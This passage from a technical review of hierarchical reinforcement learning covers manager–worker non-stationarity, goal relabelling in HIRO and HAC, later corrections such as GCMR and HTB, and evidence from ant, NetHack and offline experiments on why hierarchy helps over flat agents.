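λ [ V(s, g) − V*(s, g) ]

*V* is the goal reward the current worker expects to earn, V* is what the best possible worker would earn, and λ sets how strong the penalty is. Suppose each value is the probability of reaching the goal, and practice could raise the worker's success to 90% at A and 95% at B. The penalty is then 0.80λ for A and 0.05λ for B, which pushes the manager further towards B. Singh and colleagues found a similar trade-off in experiments. When λ was too small, the manager set goals the worker could not reach, and when it was too large, the manager kept setting trivial goals and failed at the task.

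The exact penalty also misses goals that are bad because no worker could ever reach them. It measures only how far the worker is from its best, and for these goals *V* and V* are both zero, so the penalty is zero too.

Singh and colleagues derive a training method, DIPPER, from this formulation and test it, but they do not use the formulation to prove that the two levels converge. DIPPER approximates V* by giving a second value estimate extra training. It trains the manager on pairs of goal sequences, ranked by how often each reached the final target, instead of directly on the reward. Averaged over five runs, DIPPER outperformed HAC on three of four simulated robotics tasks, in which the workers also learned from a human demonstration. HAC did better on the fourth task, a maze.

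## Training the manager while the worker changes

Because the worker keeps learning, the same goal set in the same state leads to different results at different points in training. The manager's estimate of a goal's value can therefore be correct when it is made and wrong later. *Exploiting Local Dynamics Regularity for Reusable Skills in Offline Hierarchical RL* (2026) describes this problem, called non-stationarity, as a core challenge in training both levels together.

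### How a stored record goes out of date

Suppose a worker moves along a line and each goal lasts two steps. Early in training, the manager sets the goal +4 from position 0, and the worker moves 1 unit at each step and ends at 2. Later the worker improves and covers half the remaining distance at each step, so with the same goal it would move 2 units, then 1, and end at 3. The manager's stored record still shows that +4 leads to 2. If there is a reward at 3, the record makes +4 look useless even though the worker would now reach the reward.

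An off-policy manager learns from such records repeatedly, and some of them are very old. HIRO keeps up to 200,000 records for each level. The worker's records cover the last 200,000 steps, but the manager adds only one record every ten steps, so its records can go back 2 million steps. Since HIRO updates the worker at every step, the manager's oldest records can describe the worker as it was 2 million updates ago.

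The worker's own records do not go out of date in this way. In a given state, the same torques have the same effect on the ant whichever version of the worker chose them, and a fixed formula gives the goal reward. As *S3* points out, the worker does have to cope with a changing manager, but that affects which goals it practises and leaves its old records accurate.

Levy and colleagues identify a second cause of non-stationarity. A worker adds random variation to its actions to explore, so the same goal leads to varying results even when the worker's network stays the same.

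The manager's records lose accuracy faster when the worker changes faster. In *SHIRO*, Watanabe, Strong and Eldar (2022) prove a limit on this effect for small changes. If the worker's action probabilities change by at most ε in every state, the probabilities of where a goal leads change by at most 2εc, where *c* is the goal horizon. With *c* = 10 and ε = 0.01, the limit is 0.2. With ε = 0.05 it is 1, which rules nothing out. The result supports treating the worker as a fixed part of the environment between one manager decision and the next, but it gives little reason to trust a record that is 2 million updates old.

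The limit also grows with the goal horizon. *S3* reports that, of the horizons tested on Ant Maze, from 5 to 100 steps, 10 worked best and learning became unstable at 50 or more. This fits the theory, although long horizons also cause other problems, such as a slow response to events.

### HIRO's correction

HIRO keeps the states and rewards in an old record but changes the goal to fit the current worker. Nachum and colleagues look for the goal that would have made this worker take the old actions, so the manager's records have to include every state and action from the start of the goal to its end.

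The correction has four steps:

1. HIRO assembles ten candidate goals. One is the original goal, one is the change of state that the worker achieved, and eight are random samples from a bell curve centred on that change. For the ant's x and y position, where goals range from −10 to +10, the curve has a standard deviation of 5.
2. For each candidate, HIRO goes through the old states in order. At each one it works out how much of the goal remains and calculates the action the current worker would take.
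3. It compares those actions with the old ones and gives the candidate a score.
4. The candidate with the highest score replaces the goal in the record.

The score is

−½ Σ ‖a_i − μ(s_i, g_i)‖²

where a_i is the old action at step *i*, s_i is the old state, g_i is the part of the candidate goal that remains, and μ is the current worker. The worker explores by adding bell-curve noise to its actions. Apart from a constant, the score is therefore the logarithm of the probability that the current worker would have produced the old actions.

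In the one-dimensional example, the old states were 0 and 1, and both old actions were 1. The table shows three of the candidates HIRO might consider.

| Candidate goal | Current worker's action at 0 | Current worker's action at 1 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| +4, the original goal | 2 | 1.5 | −0.625 |
| +2, the achieved change | 1 | 0.5 | −0.125 |
| +2.5, a random sample | 1.25 | 0.75 | −0.0625 |

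For +4, the errors are 1 and 0.5. Their squares add up to 1.25, and minus half of that is −0.625. The best candidate is +2.5, which also scores highest among all possible goals. In the manager's record, +2.5 now leads to 2.

That is nearly correct, but the current worker would reach 1.875 with this goal. The error arises because HIRO evaluates the worker's second action at the old state, 1, while the current worker would be at 1.25 by then. Such differences can accumulate over ten steps.

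There may also be no goal that matches well. An ant that has learned a new way of walking may not reproduce its old torques under any goal, even though it can still reach the same places. HIRO then uses the best of its ten candidates, even if the match is poor.

Nachum and colleagues tried several alternatives in preliminary experiments, and none worked as well. One alternative keeps the original goal but weights each record by the probability of its actions under the current worker, divided by their probability under the old one. Averaged over enough data, this correction is exact. But the weight is a product over all ten steps, so it varies widely and a few records dominate the training. The weight is about 58 if every action is 1.5 times as likely under the current worker, and about 0.02 if every action is two-thirds as likely.

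Another alternative is to assume that the worker roughly completes its goals and therefore replace the old end state with one near the target. In the example, the record would show +4 leading to about 4, although the current worker would reach only 3.

HIRO's correction is still in use. *Hierarchical Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient for Autonomous Maze Navigation of Mobile Robots* (2025) applies it to robots that navigate mazes.

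### What the correction contributes

To measure the effect of the correction, Nachum and colleagues compared HIRO with three simpler agents on the ant tasks, with ten runs of each.

The first agent used old records without correcting them. It often did quite well, and the correction made a significant difference only on the harder tasks, Ant Push and Ant Fall. One likely reason is that the goal reward limits non-stationarity by training every version of the worker towards the same target. Once the worker is competent, a goal of +4 keeps producing a change of about 4. In Ant Push and Ant Fall, the worker also has to deal with a movable block, so its behaviour may take longer to settle.

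The second agent avoided the problem by training the levels one at a time. Its worker practised random goals for 2 million steps. The researchers then froze the worker and trained the manager alone. This agent did worse than HIRO on the harder navigation tasks, where the worker needs different skills at different stages and has to keep learning as the ant reaches new places. But it clearly beat HIRO on Ant Gather, where the task stays much the same throughout and general practice at moving around is enough.

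Nachum and colleagues take the Ant Gather result as a sign that their correction is imperfect. But the frozen worker also acted without exploration noise while the manager learned. The comparison therefore removes both causes of non-stationarity at once, the worker's learning and its exploration noise, and cannot show how much of the gain came from each.

The third agent was flat, and it made almost no progress on these tasks.

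### Recording the state that the worker reached

HAC also changes the goal in the manager's record, but it uses the state the worker reached instead of searching for a goal. Levy and colleagues call the result a *hindsight action transition*, since setting a goal is the manager's action. In the example, the worker was told to go to 4 and reached 2, so HAC records 2 as both the goal and the resulting state.

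The record describes an ideal worker, which always arrives where the manager sends it. The ideal worker never changes, so the record does not go out of date as the real worker improves. The manager can also learn which sequences of goals would solve the task, even though the worker cannot yet carry them out.

The three approaches give different accounts of the same two steps:

| Approach | Goal in the record | Result in the record | Where the current worker would end |
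|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | +4 | 2 | 3 |
| HIRO | +2.5 | 2 | 1.875 |
| HAC | +2 | 2 | 1.5 |

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout*, object that HAC's goals suit the past worker rather than the current one, and so make non-stationarity worse. The table partly supports this objection, because HAC's record is further than HIRO's from what the current worker would do. But HAC's record is meant to describe what the worker should eventually be able to do, and this gap shrinks as the worker gets better at reaching its goals. The real problem is that the manager may plan with skills the worker does not yet have. HAC's goal tests are designed to discourage this.

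Levy, Platt and Saenko (2018), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Hindsight*, illustrate the benefit with a row of five squares. The agent starts in square 1 and has to reach square 5. Each goal lasts up to two steps, and at first the manager always asks for square 5. Suppose the worker happens to move right every time:

- In the first episode, the worker gets from square 1 to square 3 and misses its goal. From square 3 it reaches square 5, so the manager learns that 5 is a good goal to set there.
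- In the second episode, the worker again gets from 1 to 3. HAC records 3 as the goal, and the manager now knows that square 3 is valuable, so it learns to set that goal from square 1.

One more step gives the worker the last movement it needs. A flat agent using one-step Q-learning takes four episodes. This is a best case, since a real worker would not always move right. In an actual test on nine squares, a three-level agent approached a 100% success rate after three episodes and the flat agent after eight, averaged over 50 runs. As in the 1992 maze, one-step Q-learning is a weak baseline.

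### When hindsight misleads the manager

HAC's records can be wrong in an environment with random outcomes. Suppose the worker heads for position 2, and once in 20 attempts a gust of wind carries it to 6. HAC records 6 as the goal of that attempt. All its hindsight records for that goal then show success, although the worker cannot reach 6 on purpose. If the manager starts asking for 6, the goal tests will add penalties that lower the goal's value, but that value will mix the two kinds of record and won't equal the true average return. *S3* notes more generally that goal-based methods often assume each goal has a single outcome in a given state.

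The second restriction is on the reward. HAC can determine where the ideal worker would end up but not which route it would take, so it cannot determine the rewards the worker would collect on the way. Levy and colleagues therefore require a reward that depends only on the state reached and the final target.

Liu and Jing (2026) show in *Hierarchical Time-aware Bootstrapping for Off-Policy Subgoal Value Learning* that changing the goal in the record does not make two workers' returns interchangeable. Both workers may reach the same place, one having collected a total reward of 1 and the other 10. In Ant Gather, for example, one route to a position might pass three apples and another might cross a bomb.

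HAC's top level therefore needs a task that the designer can express as a target state, such as "reach this room". It cannot learn from an arbitrary environment reward, such as apples minus bombs, which is a serious limit for a manager that is supposed to learn from whatever reward the task gives. HIRO doesn't have this limit, because it stores the rewards that the agent actually received.

### Tests with one, two and three levels

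Levy and colleagues compared two-level and three-level HAC agents with a flat agent. The tasks included grid worlds, with 50 runs each, and four simulated robotics tasks, with at least seven runs each. In the robotics tasks, the agent had to swing up and balance a pendulum, move a robot arm to a target, or walk an ant to a target in an open space or through four rooms.

Three levels did better than two on every task, and two did better than one. The flat, one-level agent also relabelled its goals in hindsight, so the advantage does not come only from hindsight at the bottom level. The three-level agents allowed 10 attempts at each level, while the two-level agents generally allowed 20 to 30. An extra level gives each policy a shorter sequence to learn, which is the benefit Levy and colleagues expected.

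A two-level HAC beat HIRO on three tasks, the pendulum, the arm and the open-space ant. Levy and colleagues suggest that HIRO's manager may have to wait for its worker to settle before it can learn usefully, while HAC's does not. But HIRO also lacked HAC's hindsight goals, which matter a great deal when rewards are sparse. The experiment therefore shows that HAC as a whole suits tasks with a target state and a sparse reward, but not that recording the state reached is a better correction than HIRO's.

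### Discarding old experience or imagining new experience

An on-policy manager, such as FuN's, trains only on recent behaviour, but its critic must still adjust as the worker changes with each update. HIRO uses off-policy learning because on-policy learning needs more data, and a few million steps on a physical robot already take several days.

Director's imagined runs are also on-policy, but they require less interaction with the environment. Its world model predicts the result of each action, so it can learn from old experience, which remains accurate about those results as the worker changes.

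The learned model in *S3* lacks this advantage. It predicts where a whole goal will lead, and it trains on stored goals and results from earlier workers, so its data go out of date just as a manager's records do. *S3* acknowledges that the model could add to the instability, but argues that the worker's gradual improvement provides a useful curriculum.

### Relabelling with a learned model

Wang and colleagues' method, GCMR, adds a learned model to HIRO's correction. HIRO evaluates the current worker at states it might never visit, so for each candidate goal, GCMR runs the current worker in the model and compares the resulting actions with the old ones.

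Predictions over many steps are unreliable, so GCMR blends each predicted state with the recorded one. The prediction starts with no weight and gains it gradually. With a horizon of 10, the recorded state still has about two-thirds of the weight at the last action. For the same reason, Wang and colleagues change only the goal and keep the final state and rewards unchanged.

They also found that relabelling could produce goals far from any the manager had set, which made training unstable. GCMR therefore moves the old goal a fixed distance towards the new one instead of replacing it. On a large ant maze, performance suffered when this distance was too small or too large, so the designer has to tune it.

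Adding GCMR to an existing method made learning more stable and improved success across a range of maze and robot-arm tasks. GCMR also includes two other changes to the worker's training, so the overall gain cannot be attributed to better relabelling alone.

### Calculating the goal directly

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Optimal Level Synchronization* (Kim, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) replaces HIRO's search with a calculation. HIRO tries only ten candidate goals, which is very few when a goal for the ant has 15 numbers. If the worker were an invertible function, one could run it backwards to find the goal that would produce a given action.

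Some neural networks are invertible by design, but their inputs and outputs must have the same number of dimensions. The ant's actions have eight dimensions, so an invertible worker could take only eight-dimensional goals. Kim and colleagues avoid this limit by training an ordinary network to act and an invertible network alongside it, which they run backwards to find the new goal. The calculation is exact for the invertible network, but it is accurate for the acting worker only to the extent that the two networks behave alike.

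The experiments covered two versions each of Ant Push and Ant Fall. With HIRO's standard goals, the method started more slowly than HIRO on one version of Ant Push but ended considerably better. On one version of Ant Fall, it learned much faster but finished slightly below HIRO. It was slightly ahead on the other two tasks. With a different goal space, the method did best on three of the four tasks, and HIRO did best on the fourth.

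These comparisons are somewhat biased toward the new method. In the tests with a changed goal space, Kim and colleagues tuned the network sizes for their own agent on each task, then gave HIRO the same sizes. They also chose which of two versions of their algorithm to use on each task. The results suggest that a better search for the goal can help, but not that it reliably solves the problem.

### Learning the value of the original goal

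Liu and Jing's method starts from a drawback that even perfect relabelling has. In the line example, the manager learns about +2.5 from HIRO's corrected record but gets no direct information about +4, the goal it chose and may want to choose again. In stored records from 16 trained agents that used relabelling, Liu and Jing found that only 27.9% of the training inputs kept their original goal.

Their method, Hierarchical Time-aware Bootstrapping (HTB), estimates the value of a goal at every step instead of only once per goal. Let V_t(s, g) be the environment return that the agent can expect if the current worker follows goal *g* for *t* more steps and the manager then chooses again. Let Q_t(s, g, a) be the same return if the next action is *a*. Then, on average,

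Q_t(s, g, a) = r + V_{t−1}(s′, g′) if t > 1

Q_t(s, g, a) = r + γ V_c(s′, g_new) if t = 1

where *r* is the environment reward, s′ is the next state, g′ is what remains of the goal, and g_new is the manager's next goal. V_t is the value of Q_t for the action that the current worker would take.

The first equation applies while the goal is in force, and the second applies when the manager is about to replace it. HTB needs the countdown *t* because a goal with one step left can be worth much less than the same goal with nine steps left.

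Each update relies only on what one action did in one state, which does not depend on which worker took the action or why. To value the goal +4 from position 0, HTB needs the outcome of the current worker's 2-unit move. Any record of a 2-unit move from 0 will do, even if the worker was pursuing a different goal. Without such a record, HTB has to generalise from other actions, so it still depends on varied experience.

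HTB splits each action's value into a part shared by all actions and a correction for the particular action, to make generalising easier. With both policies frozen, Liu and Jing trained two critics on the same data, one with the shared part and one without, and measured their errors on actions whose returns had been withheld. The shared part reduced the average error from 8.50 to 1.13 on a task with sparse rewards, and from 50.45 to 19.29 on one with frequent rewards.

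HTB gives one-step updates only 5% of the weight in training, because errors can build up along a chain of them. The other 95% goes to longer returns that use HIRO-style relabelling, with a separate new goal for each remaining stretch of actions.

After 10 million steps, HTB succeeded in 32.8% of episodes on Ant Fall, compared with 9.6% for Liu and Jing's own version of HIRO. The difference was 23.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 8.8 to 39.2. On Ant Push, HTB succeeded in 14.0% of episodes and HIRO in none, but the interval for the difference included zero. Each result is an average over five runs.

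HIRO's best policies originally reached 66% on Ant Fall and 92% on Ant Push, so HTB's lead is over a weak reproduction of HIRO. An experiment that changed only the training mix provides better evidence for the one-step updates. Adding them at 5% raised success on Ant Fall by 19.2 points with relabelling and by 19.6 points without it.

Liu and Jing's results also cast doubt on whether relabelling helps. On Reacher, a goal-reaching task, they tried 64 combinations of settings that mixed the two kinds of update, and 60 of them did better without relabelling. In the version with sparse rewards, turning relabelling off raised HTB's success rate from 32.4% to 96.1%. An agent that used only the longer returns, also without relabelling, reached 95.4%, so HTB's one-step updates added almost nothing there.

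On Ant Push and Ant Fall, relabelling helped with some training mixes and hurt with others, possibly because the relabelled and original goals move the same network's weights in different directions. On sparse Reacher, the gradients from HTB's two kinds of update had an average cosine similarity of 0.84 without relabelling and 0.31 with it.

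## What hierarchy contributes over a flat agent

In a fully observed Markov task, the state contains everything relevant to the next decision, so some flat policy is optimal. Adding a manager therefore cannot raise the best possible return, and limiting the set of goals can lower it. Any gain from hierarchy must come from how the agent learns or from the experience it collects.

### Four hypotheses and four ant tasks

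*Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?* (Nachum et al., 2019) sorts the usual explanations for hierarchy's benefits into four hypotheses. A benefit may arise during training or during exploration, and in either case it may arise because goals last for many steps or because they describe meaningful results.

| | Because goals last many steps | Because goals describe meaningful results |
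|---|---|---|
| Training | Rewards pass back through fewer updates | Values are easier to learn for changes of position than for joint torques |
| Exploration | A random choice persists, so the ant travels further | Trying random destinations is more useful than trying random torques |

The experiments used four tasks with the simulated ant: Ant Maze, Ant Push, Ant Block and Ant Block Maze. In the last two, the ant has to push a small block to a target. The researchers defined every goal as a change in the ant's x and y position so that a poor goal space would not distort the results.

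HIRO performed best of the three hierarchical methods tested over 10 million steps. A flat agent made almost no progress, even with multi-step returns, which add up several rewards before using the value function's estimate.

### Varying the goal horizon in two places

The goal horizon *c* normally sets both how many steps each of the manager's training records covers and how long the agent pursues each goal while collecting experience. Nachum and colleagues gave HIRO a separate setting for each role and varied one while keeping the other at 10.

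For training, any horizon above 1 was enough. A horizon of 1 did much worse on Ant Maze and Ant Push, but the longer ones showed no clear pattern. For collecting experience, longer horizons tended to help on every task except Ant Maze, where they made no difference. Even when the manager set a new goal at every step, the agent often made real progress on tasks where the flat agent made almost none. How long each goal lasts therefore explains only part of the gap between the two agents.

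### The shadow agent

The researchers then trained a flat "shadow" agent alongside HIRO. Each agent collected its own experience, but the shadow agent trained on 70% its own experience and 30% HIRO's. If a manager makes learning easier because positions are simpler to reason about than torques, the shadow agent should have done worse than HIRO despite having good data.

With three-step returns, the shadow agent did about as well as HIRO on three tasks and slightly worse on Ant Maze. A flat network can evidently learn these tasks from individual actions once it has useful experience. The result is less informative about how HIRO obtained that experience. Some of it came after HIRO's manager had learned to choose good goals, so the shadow agent was learning partly from HIRO's successes.

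### Exploring without a manager

Two further agents had to find the rewards without HIRO's help.

*Explore & Exploit* has one policy that maximises the environment reward and another that practises reaching goals. The goals come from a random process that drifts around the ant's surroundings, so no manager learns to choose them. At fixed intervals the agent picks which policy acts next, choosing the goal-reaching one with 20% probability. Both policies learn from the experience that either one collects.

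*Switching Ensemble* trains five flat policies on the environment reward, without goals, and picks one at random at fixed intervals. Because the policies differ, each takes the ant somewhere slightly different during its interval.

Explore & Exploit and Switching Ensemble both used three-step returns, and each matched HIRO on three of the four tasks. Explore & Exploit fell short on Ant Block Maze, and Switching Ensemble on Ant Push. Switching at every step was almost always worse than letting each policy act for longer.

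Explore & Exploit is the more informative comparison for feudal agents because it keeps a goal-reaching policy much like HIRO's worker and removes only the learned choice of goals. Random goals were enough to match HIRO on three tasks. But neither method matched HIRO on all four, and a designer would not know beforehand which one to use.

Nachum and colleagues conclude that the hierarchy's main benefit on these tasks is better exploration, through both lasting and meaningful choices. They found that longer training records help only by providing multi-step returns, which a flat agent can also use. The meaning of the goals made no noticeable difference to training. They report that Jong, Hester and Stone reached a similar view of options in 2008, finding that most of the benefit beyond exploration came from replaying stored experience.

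In an appendix experiment, merging an agent's separate networks into one network with several outputs consistently lowered performance, most of all for HIRO and Explore & Exploit. Separate networks are therefore another source of the gain, and they do not require a manager.

The study covers only hierarchies with a fixed goal horizon, on four related tasks with goals the designers knew were suitable. It does not test whether a trained worker helps on a new task, which was a main attraction of the 1992 maze learner. Nachum and colleagues note that tasks with rarer rewards may need other kinds of exploration. On such tasks, Director later beat a flat agent that had its own exploration bonus.

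### When a decomposition saves experience

*Sample Complexity of Goal-Conditioned Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Robert, Pike-Burke and Faisal, 2023) derives a lower bound on the experience a manager and worker need when they learn together. Experience is measured as the number of episodes in which the agent's expected return is more than ε below the optimum.

For a flat agent, let S be the number of states, A the number of actions and H the number of steps in an episode. Leaving out constants and a logarithmic term, an earlier result shows that the hardest tasks of this size require at least

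S × A × H² / ε²

episodes. For the hierarchy, Robert and colleagues prove a minimum of

max( S_W × G × A × c², S_M × G × H_M² ) / ε²

Here S_W and S_M are the numbers of states that the worker and manager distinguish, G is the number of goals, and H_M is the number of goals in an episode, so H = c × H_M. The first term is for the worker and the second for the manager. Only the larger term counts, so a good decomposition divides the difficulty evenly between them.

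A hypothetical maze has 100 identical rooms, each with 25 cells and four exits. The worker sees only its cell within the room and the exit it has to reach, while the manager sees only the room. An episode has 400 steps, divided into 20 goals of 20 steps each.

| Learner | Calculation | Minimum, before dividing by ε² |
|---|---|---|
| Flat agent | 2,500 × 4 × 400² | 1.6 billion |
| Worker | 25 × 4 × 4 × 20² | 160,000 |
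| Manager | 100 × 4 × 20² | 160,000 |

The hierarchy's minimum is 10,000 times smaller. If every room had a different layout, the worker would have to distinguish all 2,500 cells, and its minimum would rise to 16 million. Reusing what the worker learned in one room therefore accounts for a factor of 100. Offering the manager every cell as a possible goal, which is more than it needs, would raise both levels' minimums to 1 million.

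A lower bound gives the least experience any algorithm could need, and an actual algorithm may need far more, so these figures do not prove that a hierarchy saves this much experience. Robert and colleagues recommend their bound as a sanity check on a proposed decomposition and leave open whether any algorithm can reach it.

They also tested a simple algorithm whose manager learns only from goals that the worker reached, much like the rule in the 1992 system. It had little advantage over flat Q-learning on mazes of 4 and 16 identical rooms, but a large one as the number of rooms grew towards 1,024. When the rooms had four different layouts, the worker had more to learn, and the maze had to be larger before the hierarchy helped.

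### Guarantees for learning both levels

In *Sample Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Best Policy Identification*, Jonsson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) prove an upper bound on the number of episodes needed by their algorithm, which learns both levels in parallel. When an episode's rewards add up to at most 1, this bound is smaller than the corresponding flat algorithm's by a factor of S_M, the number of high-level states, which is 100 in the example.

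With more frequent rewards, the hierarchy's bound is smaller only if the number of rooms, S_M, is greater than c², where c is the goal horizon. A goal horizon of 20 would require more than 400 rooms.

The saving comes from pooling experience across rooms. When the agent tries a move in one room, it also learns about that move in every other room, because the designer has told the algorithm that the rooms work alike. The flat algorithm does not have this information. Jonsson and colleagues describe a 2020 algorithm by Wen and colleagues that exploited similar repetition without learning a hierarchical policy. Much of the proved benefit may therefore come from knowing that parts of the task repeat, which a flat policy can also use.

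The proof also requires that a worker whose policy is nearly optimal under the goal reward end up in nearly the same places as the best worker and collect nearly the same environment reward.

Suppose a worker earns 1 for leaving through the north door and 0.99 for the south door. A worker that always goes south earns almost the maximum reward but leaves the manager in the wrong room. Jonsson and colleagues say that in every example they know of that meets their conditions, the workers finish in a single state with certainty, but few learned workers are that reliable.

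The two theories appear to conflict because Robert and colleagues' minimum grows with the number of rooms and Jonsson and colleagues' bound does not. Jonsson and colleagues believe the manager's term in the earlier result applies only when the manager has to learn from experience where each goal leads. Their algorithm instead calculates this from what it has learned about the worker's individual moves.

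Both theories assume that someone has already found a suitable decomposition. Robert and colleagues also assume that the worker can reach every goal and that the goals are sufficient to solve the task. *Efficient Exploitation of Hierarchical Structure in Sparse Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Drappo, Robert and colleagues, 2025) also starts from a known decomposition and rare rewards. An agent that has to discover its own goals uses extra experience and computation to find them, and Klissarov and colleagues argue that the goals must later save at least as much as the agent used.

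A hierarchy would lose all its advantage over a flat agent if the manager could choose any behavior for the worker. *Abstraction for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that a hierarchy needs more experience than a flat agent if its skills must cover every possible sequence of actions. With four actions and ten steps, there are 4¹⁰, or about a million, such sequences.

### Billions of steps in NetHack

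The ant experiments lasted 10 million steps, so a flat agent might just have needed more training. Henaff and colleagues tested this possibility with Scalable Option Learning (SOL), a hierarchical method that runs almost as fast as a flat one. In NetHack, a dungeon game in which a successful run often takes 10,000 to 100,000 steps, SOL processes 43,000 steps a second and HIRO processes 55. HIRO would therefore need about 17 years to complete SOL's 30 billion training steps.

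SOL's manager picks one of a few reward functions the designer supplied, rather than setting a target state, and decides how many steps the worker should spend maximising that reward. In NetHack, the choices were to increase the score or to recover health, and the manager learned from the score.

Henaff and colleagues compared four agents to separate the effect of the hierarchy from the effect of the extra reward:

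| | Score only | Score and health |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | Baseline | About the same |
| Hierarchical | About the same | Clearly higher |

Neither the hierarchy nor the health reward helped alone. The flat agent received a fixed mixture of the two rewards, which discouraged it from fighting because it lost health in fights. SOL could fight for a while and then switch to healing. In a smaller task with a horde of zombies, where the agent has to retreat to a temple to recover, the other agents stalled at about five kills while SOL kept improving.

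The designer's choice of rewards was not essential in the smaller tasks. SOL reached a similar final score, though more slowly, when it learned most of its reward functions by training its policies to visit different states.

Longer training did remove the need for a hierarchy elsewhere. Flat agents eventually solved all three standard PointMaze mazes, in which the agent moves a simple point, so Henaff and colleagues designed a harder, G-shaped maze where the agent must first move away from the target. SOL succeeded there about 70% of the time, and the other agents never did. However, SOL's extra rewards included one for moving in each compass direction, which helps considerably in a maze.

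SOL also uses a single network for both levels, with only 3% more parameters than the flat agent. Separate networks helped in the 2019 study, but a hierarchy can evidently succeed without them.

### Exploration or longer planning?

SOL's results do not show whether the manager improves exploration or helps the agent learn from distant rewards. Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* with HBS, an extension of SOL. The HBS manager sets a weight for each of five reward functions instead of picking one, so the worker can pursue food and experience points at the same time. The main reward is for revealing new parts of the dungeon.

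In training runs of 40 billion steps, HBS learned more slowly than SOL and the flat agents at first, overtook them after about 5 billion steps and finished highest. This is the reverse of the usual claim that hierarchies need less experience. Stopping at 1 billion steps would have favoured the flat agent.

To test whether the manager was planning further ahead, Matthews and colleagues varied its discount factor and kept the worker's at 0.999. Both discount factors applied to each game step, which avoids the problem of discounting once per goal. The flat agent's performance improved as its discount factor rose to 0.9995, then collapsed at higher values. HBS's performance barely changed, and it beat the best flat agent even when the manager had a short planning horizon, with a discount factor of about 0.99.

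Matthews and colleagues infer that the benefit comes from exploration rather than reasoning over long periods. The discount test is good evidence against long-period reasoning as the explanation, at least for the manager. The evidence for exploration is less direct, because they did not train a shadow agent on HBS's experience. They suggest that HBS in effect adjusts exploration bonuses automatically during a game. HBS's score generally rose as they added reward functions, while SOL's fell, which supports this suggestion.

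This problem was harder for the flat agent because its designers had to choose one fixed set of weights. With three possible weights for each of four extra rewards, there were 81 combinations, too many to test at this scale. They tried each reward separately and all four together, so an untested combination may produce a better flat agent.

### Gains without exploration

Offline learning is a cleaner test because the agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and never explores, so the manager cannot help by collecting better data. *Flattening Hierarchies with Policy Bootstrapping* (Zhou and Kao, 2025) compared agents on recordings from a large ant maze, where the task was to reach a given destination. A flat agent succeeded 16% of the time and a version of HIQL succeeded 90% of the time. HIQL trains its value function on single steps, so multi-step returns do not explain the gap either.

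One explanation is that distant destinations give a weak signal. Suppose the agent receives a reward of −1 at each step until it arrives, and γ is 0.99. Moving one step closer raises the value by 0.91 when the destination is 10 steps away, but by only 0.007 when it is 500 steps away. A small error in the value function can hide a difference as small as 0.007. HIQL's worker compares actions by how much they help it reach a nearby goal, where the difference is large. Its manager compares states several steps apart, whose values also differ more than those of adjacent states.

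Zhou and Kao tested this explanation with an agent that used a manager only during training. The manager proposed a nearby goal, and the agent judged each recorded action by its value for reaching that goal. The resulting flat policy succeeded 55% of the time, so the clearer signal explained roughly half the gap.

They attribute much of the rest to the recordings. A recorded action is usually a sensible way to reach a state that came a few steps later, but often a poor way to reach a distant one. HIQL's worker trains to reach nearby states, so it sees many more examples of good actions.

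A flat policy can gain this advantage too. Zhou and Kao's method, SAW, first trains a policy on nearby goals. It then trains a second policy to choose similar actions when given only the final destination. This training gives the most weight to nearby states that lead towards that destination. Neither stage uses a manager. On 20 datasets of recorded movement and object-handling tasks, SAW matched or beat the earlier methods, including the hierarchical ones.

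These results suggest that hierarchy helps with more than exploration, and that the additional gain comes from training on nearby goals. Once trained, the agent did not need to make decisions at two levels.

### A billion recorded steps

In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) tested whether enough data would let flat offline agents catch up. They generated up to a billion recorded steps for each of four difficult simulated robot tasks, about 1,000 times the usual amount. None of the four standard flat methods solved all the tasks, and performance often levelled off well below 100%. Enlarging the network to 591 million parameters helped on some tasks but did not remove the problem.

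Park and colleagues separate two difficulties that grow with the length of a task. The first is that errors build up in the value function. They demonstrated this with a simulated combination lock, in which the agent has to remember the correct action at each of up to 4,096 positions and any mistake sends it back to the start. With one-step updates, the errors grew with the distance from the end. Updates over 64 steps greatly reduced them, more than a larger network or a lower learning rate did.

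The second difficulty is that, even with perfect values, a flat policy has to learn which joint movement suits each distant destination, and this can depend on the layout of the whole environment. When a manager sets an intermediate state as the goal, the worker has a simpler relationship between goals and movements to learn.

The robot experiments tested remedies for each difficulty. Giving a flat agent multi-step returns substantially improved its results on many tasks, which agrees with the 2019 study. Splitting the policy into two levels helped on a different set of tasks. The clearest evidence for the split comes from two agents that only imitated the recordings, with no reward and no value function, so neither exploration nor multi-step returns can explain the difference between them. On the task of moving eight cubes, the flat agent failed completely, while the two-level agent had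 some success.

Park and colleagues then combined the remedies in a method called SHARSA. Its manager learns to propose states that appear later in the recordings and picks the proposal with the highest estimated value. A version of SHARSA was the only method to make meaningful progress on all four tasks, though it did not master them all.

This is the strongest case here that the two-level policy itself helps. It is incomplete because none of the flat agents in the comparison was trained the way Zhou and Kao propose. The experiments also used the robots' exact states and avoided destinations unlike those in the recordings, so they do not show how well the methods would work with camera images or gaps in the data.

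Shortening the horizon by training on short segments can make learning fail, however much data the agent has. Nidadala and Guthi (2026) demonstrate this with small constructed tasks in *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. In one task, a greedy action earns a reward of 1 at every step but triggers a large penalty just after the segment ends. An agent that adds up only the rewards within the segment will always choose the greedy action.

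The result applies to methods that ignore everything beyond the segment. Most managers, including SHARSA's, add an estimate of the value of the state where the segment ends. That estimate can reflect the penalty if it is accurate and the state records whether the agent has been greedy.

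## Managers over pretrained models and language-model sub-agents

Recorded behaviour can also provide a competent worker before the manager starts to learn. In FeUdal Networks and HIRO, both levels start from random weights, so the manager's early experience comes from a worker whose behaviour soon changes. A model that has learned from recordings or text can already carry out many goals. The designer can freeze it, which keeps the manager's past experience accurate, or continue training both levels from a better starting point. But a frozen worker can't learn anything new that the task requires, which helps explain why freezing the worker hurt HIRO on its harder navigation tasks.

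### A manager inside a sequence model

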